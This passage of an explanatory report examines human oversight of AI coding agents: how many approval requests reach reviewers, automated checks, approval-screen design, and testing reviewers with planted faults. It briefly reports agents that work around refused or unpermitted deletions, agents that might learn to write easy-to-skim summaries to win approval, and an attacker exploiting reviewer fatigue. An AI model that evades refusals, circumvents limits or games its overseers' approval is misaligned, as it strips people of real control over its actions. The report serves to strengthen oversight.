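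Four of the eight unknown cells are in the rows for trained physicians, whose work most resembles that of professional reviewers. An employer could fill some of these gaps by testing its own staff. For example, it could show a traffic light to a random half of its reviewers for a month, put equal numbers of known faulty and known sound items in both groups' queues, and count how many of each kind each group stops.

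## Setting volume and material so that trained reviewers can still review

Training helps only if reviewers have time to use it. Suppose a company can pay for four hours of review a day. If its coding agents make 1,000 requests a day and a person has to answer them all, each request gets about 14 seconds, but if only 60 reach a person, each gets four minutes.

A reviewer can read a command and click in 14 seconds. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed 80 volunteers who approved or denied requests from a simulated agent. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the next action took a median of 16 seconds and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the supporting evidence linked to each action took 33 seconds and approved 24%. At 33 seconds each, a reviewer could handle about 430 requests in four hours.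 Opening a test log and comparing it with a report would usually take longer.

The company therefore has to decide which requests a person should see. One possible division of the 1,000 requests looks like this:

| Route | Example | Requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without approval | Listing the files in a project | 600 |
| An automated check clears it | Editing code when earlier versions are safely stored | 340 |
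| The automated check sends it to a person | Running an unfamiliar program from the internet | 40 |
| Always goes to a person | Deleting customer records | 20 |

### Which actions need no human

An action can run without approval if a mistake would do no harm or would be easy to undo, because reading such requests isn't worth a reviewer's time. But people can define the exempt actions too broadly. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed every shell command to run without asking. Another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

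Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file breaks the user's instruction. An exemption should therefore depend on what data an action uses and where the data goes, as well as on the type of command.

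Letting users write the rules may not reduce the number of prompts much. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This group chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions still reached them as prompts. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. A company that wants fewer prompts will have to set some of these rules itself.

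### What an automated check can screen

An automated check processes every request at the same pace all day, and in Anthropic's experiment it stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. But *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for often offering only a choice between constant prompts and an AI reviewer that users can barely control.

Anthropic also compared the two methods in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The gap persisted at every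 severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions, because the comparison covers only flagged ones. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones. Serious harm in flagged sessions would then affect 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automated ones, and manual approval would look slightly safer. If the systems flagged both kinds at the same rate, the automated check would still look safer. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates.

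### Which requests should go to a person

One approach is to give reviewers the cases the AI is unsure about. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants judged whether statements were true with the help of an AI system's estimate of the probability. The estimates were calibrated, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement.

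When the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When the AI was confident, people did worse than they would have by following it, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure.

In the second stage, people who judged every statement while seeing the AI's estimate were right 72.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when the AI decided the cases where its estimate was confident and people judged only those it rated between 33% and 69% likely to be true. The AI alone would have been right about 73.3% of the time, so people improved accuracy, but only on the uncertain cases.

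A company would have to change this rule before applying it to an agent's commands, because Agarwal and colleagues counted every mistake equally. Suppose an automated check is 99% sure that a command is harmless, but a mistake would destroy 1,000 hours of work. The expected loss is ten hours, so a reviewer who catches half of such mistakes saves five hours on average for four minutes of reading. Irreversible actions should therefore go to a person even when the check is confident. Agarwal and colleagues could also calibrate their check's confidence against thousands of statements with known answers, whereas the company would have to test whether its own check is calibrated.

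Sending more requests to a person could also make the outcome worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a computer model of a reviewer who tires. In one version, the reviewer is 100% reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan applied the model to 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, 83 of which should not have run without approval. Sending all 125 to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while sending 64% of the 125 let 42% of the dangerous ones through. The best share to send was 64% for a reviewer who began to tire after 10 requests and 72% for one who began to tire after 50.

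Turan did not test any people. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers get worse with every request and never recover. The model also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes at first, whereas Anthropic's testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The percentages are therefore no guide to how many requests a real company should send. But the model does show that the company needs to measure how its reviewers' catch rate changes between, say, the 10th request and the 100th.

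In the same model, an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it sent only 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the malicious one had any chance.

### What hospitals learned from cutting alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as two drugs that may interact. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override is not necessarily careless, because the alert may be a duplicate or the doctor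 may have a good reason to use both drugs.

Bakker and colleagues planned a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. Experts judged which drug interactions mattered in intensive care, and the software stopped warning about the rest. The units switched to the new alerts one at a time, in random order. Patients then received 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review in German. But four of the nine units had no such alerts beforehand, so the trial gave them more alerts. Every unit also received training and reports on its performance. The result supports choosing alerts carefully but doesn't isolate the effect of reducing their number.

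*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Japanese university hospital removed two types of alert that had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. One flagged powerful drugs, and the other flagged prescriptions containing seven or more drugs. Prescriptions of powerful drugs did not rise sharply after the change. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, so a few doctors had probably been heeding that alert. The hospital observed no resulting harm to patients, but nobody measured whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

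Doctors can accept a larger share of alerts without paying more attention if useless alerts are removed. At one American centre, 92% of alerts were clinically insignificant, and acceptance improved after a redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. If doctors had always followed the eight useful alerts in every 100 and ignored the rest, removing 75 useless ones would have raised the share they followed from 8% to 32%.

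Yan's experiment gives a more direct reason not to assume that people who get fewer prompts will use the time they save to look harder. People who were asked about every action answered 18 prompts and approved 40% of the seven excessive actions. In another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions automatically, leaving ten prompts, and people approved 46% of the same seven. This group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the first group, but was no stricter. The difference between 40% and 46% could be chance, and 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue. Some participants may also have approved excessive actions because they welcomed the extra help, since most were happy for the assistant to call the airport.

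Moving requests from prompts into a log for later reading leaves the requested actions effectively unreviewed if nobody has set aside time to read the log. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians responded much more often to alerts that interrupted them than to alerts that did not.

### Rare, hard cases and a false sense of safety

Screening can raise the share of faults in a reviewer's queue, which should help against the tendency to miss rare targets. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 daily requests are faulty and 9 of those are among the 60 that reach a person. Faults then make up 15% of the reviewer's queue instead of 1%. A reviewer who catches 80% of the nine stops about seven of the original ten faults, approves the other two, and never sees the one that screening missed.

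The outcome is different if the check blocks obvious dangers and passes on only the doubtful cases. If it blocks eight of the nine, the reviewer gets 52 requests containing a single fault, the hardest for the check to classify. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automating the easy work leaves people with the difficult part and fewer chances to practise. A reviewer who sees dozens of sound requests in a row may also conclude that the check catches everything.

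The company can guard against this by telling reviewers what the check misses and by sending them a random sample of the requests the check cleared. But a sample is a weak safeguard against rare mistakes. If one of the 340 cleared requests is faulty each day, a daily sample of 20 will include it about once every 17 days. The sample also raises the reviewer's load from 60 requests to 80, which leaves three minutes for each.

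### Whether to group requests into plans

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Users may also find more to disagree with in a plan, since it proposes one approach among several and they can reject it as a matter of taste, whereas a command that lists files gives them nothing to object to. Plans also give users more information to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line.

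To compare plans and single requests fairly, researchers could put the same harmful step, such as deleting a folder that a billing program needs, into some of each. They could then compare how often people stopped the harmful and sound versions in both formats. Without such a test, we can't treat the 39% as the share of harmful steps that people catch.

Grouping steps into a plan still makes sense, because the reviewer can approve many steps with one decision and see what they are for. But a plan may leave out the dangerous detail, such as which files the agent considers unused when it proposes to "remove unused files." Approval should therefore cover only the actions the plan specifies, and each deletion or transfer of data outside the company should still need its own approval.

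Groups can also become too large to check. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed programmers' reviews of their own work during a training course. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects. At that pace, a reviewer can cover at most 800 lines in four hours, so a company whose agents write thousands of lines a day would need more than four hours of reviewer time to check them all this carefully.

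Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) reports on 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines when they read faster or when changes were larger, and Cohen recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody knew how many defects each change contained. Large changes may have had fewer defects per line, and reviewers may have read some code quickly because it was simple. Cohen's company also sold code-review software. Still, both studies support asking an agent to divide a large change into smaller ones, provided each makes sense on its own.

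### What the reviewer is shown

Hossain and colleagues gave each of four groups of 20 people a different approval screen. Each person judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
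| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined result | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

People with more information refused more safe requests, but they were also better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The d′ calculated from these averages, which measures that ability, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the last screen. Most of the gain came from adding facts. The last two groups had the same facts, and the difference between their approval rates could be chance.

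The last screen did not help people catch dangers that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with it, the same number as with the log. The screen also relies on software to trace where each file came from. In a separate test, that software missed about 11% of the violations, and a reviewer would see no sign of them in the summary. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers may have been more alert than people at work.

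A useful approval screen would therefore quote the original instruction, show the exact action and what it will change, and link to the records behind any summary. Salerno and colleagues also suggest showing whether the action can be undone, which would help reviewers decide where to spend their four minutes.

### Shifts and second reviewers

Cohen advised stopping a code review after 60 to 90 minutes. Evidence from other kinds of review is less clear. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested the effect of long sessions in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (2016), a trial with about 1.2 million women in England. Two readers examined each woman's breast X-rays, in batches that averaged about 32 women. If readers missed more cancers towards the end of a batch, having the second reader work in the opposite order should have caught some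 of them. Reversing the order made no difference to the number of cancers found, and detection did not decline as readers worked through a batch.

Those readers were specialists on a familiar task, so the result doesn't prove that reviewers of AI output can work for hours without a break. It does suggest that a company should set its own limit by comparing catch rates early and late in a session. Short sessions devoted to review also keep reviewers from having to answer prompts in the middle of other work, but agents must wait for the next session.

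A second reviewer can catch what the first missed. If each catches 80% of faults and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%. If each also stops 5% of sound requests, together they stop nearly 10%. In practice their mistakes will overlap, especially if both see the same uninformative prompt. In Skitka's flight simulator study, pairs working together did no better than individuals. The second reviewer should therefore decide before seeing the first one's answer and, where possible, check a different source.

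Having two people read every request would halve the time for each, so it makes sense to reserve second readings for irreversible actions. In the example, second readings of the 20 requests for such actions, plus the sample of 20 cleared requests, would bring the total to 100 readings a day, or 2 minutes 24 seconds each.

### The dispute over approving each action

Some technology companies now doubt that people should approve agents' actions one by one. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues in remarks reported by The Next Web that people asked to approve actions repeatedly start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to nurses who answer every alarm on their first day but miss a real emergency after weeks of false ones.

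Amazon instead gives each agent its own identity, so that the records show which agent acted and for whom. Whoever deploys an agent is responsible for what it does, and fixed rules forbid destructive actions. Google likewise says that AI leads its cyber defence and people oversee it. IBM wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development and warns that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

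Brandwine argues by analogy rather than from measurement, though Anthropic's experiment with testers supports his argument. Under his alternative, making somebody responsible encourages them to deploy agents carefully, but it does not restore a deleted database. Rules against destructive actions help only if they cover the action in question, and Brandwine describes agents that look for another way when they lack permission to delete something.

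Anthropic, which has handed most approvals to its automated check, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The two companies disagree less than they seem to, because Brandwine objects to constant approvals and Anthropic's advice concerns a few important ones. It is still uncertain whether people who see only a few high-stakes requests will review them well. The results from Yan and from Anthropic's early prompts suggest that a shorter queue is not enough, but the reviewers in those experiments were untrained and had little at stake. Until someone tests trained reviewers with good information and a short queue, it is reasonable to drop human approval for routine actions and keep it for irreversible ones, where stopping even half of the mistakes would justify the time.

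### Authority over the queue, and targets for speed

A limit on volume works only if somebody enforces it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, according to the level of risk. When requests exceed it, the system should delay them, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. If a reviewer has time for 60 requests at 4 minutes each and 90 arrive, either 30 must wait or the time for each falls to 2 minutes 40 seconds. Unanswered requests should stay blocked, because automatic approval after a delay would let them through without review when the queue is long.

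Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access and reverse what it has done. Rejecting a single command may not be enough. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way. Reviewers need to be able to forbid a result, such as any deletion of customer records, and not just individual commands. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A reviewer who receives prompts for that reason should be able to pause the agent and examine the whole session before answering the next prompt.

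Reviewers can't do this work alone. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, conclude from fieldwork in a biology laboratory that people can intervene in time only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. They say the companies that build agents and those that deploy them share responsibility for meeting these conditions.

Speed targets can undo these arrangements. Suppose a manager expects one reviewer to clear 60 requests in four hours. A reviewer who approves each one after 30 seconds finishes in half an hour. A colleague who reads each for three minutes, and spends another ten minutes on each of the nine she queries, needs four and a half hours. She misses the target because of the time she spent querying the faults she found, and she will soon learn to send fewer queries despite her training.

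The manager can avoid this by allowing extra time for queries and slowing the agents down when a backlog builds. If the company keeps the target and approvals become a formality, it should at least describe the arrangement accurately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent whose approvals are only a formality is more autonomous than the company's policy states.

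## Testing reviewers on the job and keeping them qualified

Once an employer has trained its reviewers and shortened their queue, it can add cases with planted faults to the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers was a one-off test of this kind, but each person saw only one case, so it could measure only the group's performance. Airports have used the same idea for about two decades to test individual staff.

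### How airports test baggage screeners

Threat image projection is software that adds a false image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately gets a message showing whether the software had added one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the false image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. Screeners also get a message when they miss a false image.

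The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) makes the tests hard to predict. The software must give no sign that a false image is coming and vary where the threat appears. It records each screener's answers under a personal login and can store them for at least a year. Some systems instead show a prepared picture of a whole bag, and their libraries must be large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same picture twice within 12 months.

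Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners took over four years at one European airport. They compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more false images also caught more real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item, roughly the difference between catching 79% and 85%.

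Screeners caught a larger share of the false images than of the smuggled items, so the scores overstated how well they would do with real threats. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate link between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another. An employer can therefore use seeded cases to compare reviewers or follow a trend, but a score of 90% doesn't mean a reviewer stops 90% of real faults.

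It is less clear whether the tests make screeners better. The average score rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues had no comparison group, and they could not tell how much of the rise came from better detection and how much from familiarity with the images. Laboratory work gives some reason to expect a benefit. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. But those bursts were more like a concentrated practice session than like a false image in every fiftieth bag.

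Besides these tests, the European Commission's rules require airport X-ray operators to pass a standard image test before they start and to recertify at least every three years. Operators also receive an individual evaluation every six months, which helps decide what they practise next. Since January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required recertification to include a theory test or interview, an image test, and either a practical test or an evaluation of performance at work. The national authority, or a body independent of employers and trainers, must run the theory and image tests. Screeners who do not recertify within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, lose their authorisation.

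Employers of people who review AI output could copy this combination. They could use frequent seeded cases to find where a reviewer needs practice, and a less frequent, controlled test to decide whether the reviewer stays qualified.

### Planting faults in a queue of AI output

The best source of seeded cases is the employer's own record of real faults. A designer can take a sound report and add a fault that reviewers have missed before, with different details. Many of these faults should be omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that good errors required deleting text as well as altering it. One error was the removal of the sentence that explained how the main measure was calculated. The designer of a seeded work report can remove a test log in the same way, but must make sure there is no copy in another folder, because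 a reviewer who found it would be right to approve the report.

Another expert should check each case before anyone uses it. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether AI models can find flaws in machine-learning experiments, has a checker compare the original and altered designs side by side and choose the sounder one. The checker learns what the planted flaw was only after choosing, and then judges it valid, ambiguous or invalid. An employer could keep only the cases in which the checker chooses correctly and calls the flaw valid. Otherwise, reviewers could lose marks for approving something that a competent colleague would also approve.

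A seeded case must do no harm if the reviewer approves it. For a command, the software can change only the text on the screen, as in Anthropic's experiment. For a clinical note, it can remove an allergy from the draft, wait for the physician's decision and then restore the correct draft before anything enters the patient's record. In both cases, the reviewer then judges the genuine item, as a screener looks at the bag again without the false image.

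Seeded cases should come from the usual agents, in the usual format and at random intervals. If every hundredth item contained a planted fault, reviewers would soon notice the pattern.

A rejection or query should count as a catch only if the reviewer gives the planted fault as the reason. Querying the spelling in a report with a missing log, for example, doesn't count. To measure false alarms, an expert examines the ordinary items that the reviewer stopped. If the reviewer stopped 87 of 2,900 ordinary items and 58 of those were sound, the false-alarm rate is about 2%. If faults are rare, the expert can calculate this without rechecking every approval.

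Recording the reason matters for false alarms too. Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate because the airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags. Many of those bags broke a rule about liquids or electronics, so the screeners were right to stop them.

Feedback should come immediately after the decision and show the reviewer the planted fault and the evidence that revealed it. The reviewer then knows the case and may describe it to colleagues, so the employer should withdraw any case that people have discussed or that reviewers suddenly start catching much more often. At the airport, staff replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but the average score still rose to about 90%. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches that level.

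### How many cases a fair test needs

A test of 20 seeded cases can reveal a serious weakness but is too short to separate an adequate reviewer from a good one. A reviewer who catches 16 of the 20 has a measured catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94% (95% confidence interval). The illustrative competence framework for reviewers of AI agents used 16 of 20 as the pass mark for noticing missing evidence. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 70% would pass that test about 24% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% would fail it about 37% of the time.

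Showing with 95% confidence that a reviewer catches at least 90% of such faults takes 29 cases without a miss. Someone who catches exactly 90% would get through 29 in a row with probability

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047,

which is just under 5%. With only 28 cases, the probability would be 5.2%. At one seeded case per 100 items, 29 cases take 2,900 items, or nearly ten weeks for a reviewer who handles 60 a day.

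Good reviewers will often fail this test. Allowing a miss or two makes it fairer but longer:

| Misses allowed | Seeded cases needed | Items at one case per 100 | Chance that a reviewer who catches 95% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 2,900 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 4,600 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 6,100 | 41% |

A reviewer who fails the test may still be above 90%, but the employer has not yet shown it.

Some teams review too few items for this method. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. At one seeded case per 100 reviews, those reviewers would need 58 weeks to see 29 seeded cases between them. A team like this needs a higher share of seeded cases or separate test sessions.

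Ranking reviewers takes even more cases. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 took an average of 214 false images per screener. They recommend at least this level before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. At one seeded case per 100 items, a reviewer would have to handle 21,400 items to see that many. The number needed rose as the screeners improved, because their scores bunched together near the top.

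An employer can get an answer sooner by pooling a team's results. Ten reviewers who each handle 60 items a day would meet 29 seeded cases in about five working days and about 290 in ten weeks. If they caught 232 of the 290, the team's catch rate would be 80%, with an interval of about 75% to 84%, or somewhat wider if the reviewers differ greatly. This is precise enough to show whether a new approval screen has made a large difference. But a team average of 80% could come from nine people who catch 85% and one who catches 35%, so each person still needs a separate test.

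Between full tests, the employer can look at each reviewer's seeded cases in batches of ten. Even a reviewer who catches 90% will miss at least one in a batch about 65% of the time, so a single miss is a reason to go over the case with them, not to suspend them. Three or more misses are a better warning, because they would occur in about 7% of batches for a reviewer who catches 90% and in 83% for one who catches 60%. A reviewer who misses that many can take a full test away from the queue, with enough cases to show within a day or two whether they are still qualified.

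Experts should also re-examine a random sample of ordinary approvals, and any new kind of fault they find can become the basis of a seeded case.

### What approval rates, review times and comments show

Most review software records how often reviewers approve, how long they take and how much they write. None of these figures shows whether a reviewer caught a fault, but managers may be tempted to use them because they are already available.

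| Apparent warning sign | Innocent explanation | How a reviewer could game the measure | What it can still flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| High approval rate | Nearly all the requests are sound | Reject a few harmless requests | A sudden rise when neither the agent nor the work has changed |
| Little time on screen | The requests are short and familiar | Leave a request open while doing something else | Approval of a long report within seconds |
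| Few comments | The work needs no correction | Comment on spelling and layout | A reviewer who no longer asks for evidence |

Extreme approval rates can mislead as much as averages. Of the 400 people whose reviews Yu and colleagues studied, 52 never approved an AI agent's code and 5 always did. The 52 may have been strict, or they may have left comments and let a colleague approve the code.

Yu and colleagues suggest that a second person inspect the work after a long run of approvals. The length of run that should cause concern depends on the share of requests that are faulty. If 1% are faulty, even a perfect reviewer has about a 37% chance of approving 100 in a row. If 15% are faulty, a perfect reviewer would approve 30 in a row less than 1% of the time, so a run of that length deserves attention.

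Review time is more informative when a manager compares it with the difficulty of the request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on supporting people who oversee AI agents, suggests checking whether reviewers take longer over complex work and ask for more information when the stakes are higher. A programmer who spends 20 seconds on a three-line change and 20 seconds on a 300-line change probably hasn't read the second one. But more time doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the Berlin experiments, some students opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

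Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target. If managers reward long reviews, reviewers will lengthen their reviews to meet the target. Managers can avoid this by using the figures only to decide whose work to examine, then judging those reviewers on seeded cases and re-examined decisions.

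Approval rates can also rise because agents get better at producing work that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could happen if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when training agents. An agent might then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues don't measure how often this occurs.

### Objections to seeded cases

Planting faults in reviewers' work without telling them could damage their trust in their employer. Announcing the programme in advance avoids most of the deception. Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted faults, roughly how many, who sees the results and what happens after a miss. The employer only has to keep secret which cases are planted. The screeners whom Buser and colleagues studied knew that the airport was monitoring them in this way.

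Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their test scores, which gives staff a reason to warn one another about test images they recognise. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed case should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. People have less reason to cheat if they get help after a miss, so the employer gets more accurate measurements.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, which is a harder problem. Screeners can identify some false images because the images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate a representative sample of images. About a third looked unrealistic, according to Buser and colleagues. Reviewers might similarly recognise a planted report by an odd timestamp or a file name that no agent would choose.

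An employer can check for such clues by mixing 20 planted faults with 20 real ones from the past and asking reviewers who have seen none of them to tell which are which. If they do much better than chance, the planted faults contain clues. The employer can also run occasional covert tests. For example, a colleague could give an agent an incomplete set of files in a practice project and send the resulting report through the normal queue. The agent would write the report itself, so reviewers would have no edited text to recognise.

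Reviewers may also start to assume that the faults they find are only tests. Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who see threats only as false images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it hasn't added one. Covert tests with real items help correct this. Reviewers of AI output should treat every suspected fault as real and finish investigating it even after learning that it wasn't a seeded case.

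The remaining objection is that expecting planted faults makes people reject more sound work. This is likely to happen to some extent, because people who expect more faults usually need less evidence to report one. That can be useful, since people tend to miss rare faults. But if the false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 4%, reviewers would stop about 20 more sound requests in every 1,000. The employer can measure the increase by first planting faults for only a random half of the team and comparing the two halves' false-alarm rates. If the increase is too large, planting fewer faults or giving more feedback on false alarms may reduce it.

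### When to retest

Retesting at fixed intervals, such as every six months, catches gradual decline. Some events call for a test sooner.

After a model change, the test should combine cases from the new version with some unused cases from the old one. If a reviewer's catch rate falls only on the new cases, the reviewer needs to learn how the agent has changed. If it falls on both, the cause is more likely the reviewer's skill or workload.

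Absence is another reason to retrain reviewers. The European aviation rules require many security staff, though not X-ray operators, to retrain if they have not used a skill for more than six months. The illustrative framework's limit of three months is more cautious, because AI agents may have changed several times by then.

When a reviewer misses a real fault, the employer should find out whether others would have missed it. It can give several colleagues a similar case with different details. If most of them approve it, the problem is probably the approval screen or the list of expected evidence, and retraining one person will not fix it. If the others catch it, the reviewer should take a full test on that kind of fault. In either case, an expert should re-examine recent approvals of similar items, because the same fault may have got through before.

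### Keeping up the skill of working unaided

Reviewers can pass every test with AI help and still lose the knowledge they need when that help is wrong or unavailable. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge warned that automation deprives operators of practice. She also noted that many automated plants of the time depended on people who had learned by running them manually, an advantage later operators would lack. She proposed that operators take manual control briefly in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator.

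Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The closest measurement of this effect is still the colonoscopy study, in which doctors working without AI found fewer growths after AI use became routine than before, though AI may not have been the cause.

AI help can also prevent people from acquiring a skill. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), 52 programmers did tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, though results varied with how people used the assistant. This suggests that a junior programmer who has always worked with an agent may have less knowledge to draw on as a reviewer. The experiment tested learning over a short session, so it doesn't show that experienced reviewers forget what they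 know.

Experience from years ago may not be enough either. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flight experience did. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, asks whether a lawyer who has spent two years only reviewing AI-drafted contracts would still notice a strategic omission. Nobody has measured this, but the concern is reasonable, because a reviewer has to know what a complete contract contains to notice a missing clause.

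Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show how a better automated check can leave people less able to detect errors when it fails. In one example, an organisation with a very good check detects 99.3% of errors while the check is working. It sees little benefit in paying for human practice, so its people detect only 21.5% when the check first fails. With a weaker check, the organisation detects 86.8% in normal operation but keeps its people in practice, and they detect 75.0% after a failure. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show why a high detection rate with the check working is poor evidence of how many errors people would detect without it.

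In the same model, reviewers could partly make up for lost skill by being more suspicious. Letting their false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% raised detection after the failure from 21.5% to 50.6%. A company whose automated check breaks down could tell reviewers to query anything doubtful, and slow its agents down so that the extra queries don't create a backlog.

Reviewers need regular practice at the underlying task to keep their skills. A programmer could spend one day a month, about 5% of working time, finding and fixing faults without an agent. A physician could write the notes for a few consultations each week without the AI scribe. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. There is no good evidence yet on how much practice reviewers need, so these amounts are only a starting point.

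The employer should test the skill separately by giving reviewers some seeded cases with the automated check switched off and others in which the check wrongly reports no problems. A reviewer who does badly in both conditions probably needs to practise the task. One who does well without the check but accepts its mistakes needs practice at resisting wrong advice.

Somebody also has to record whether the practice takes place. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government inspectors found that the agency was in a poor position to determine how often pilots did so.
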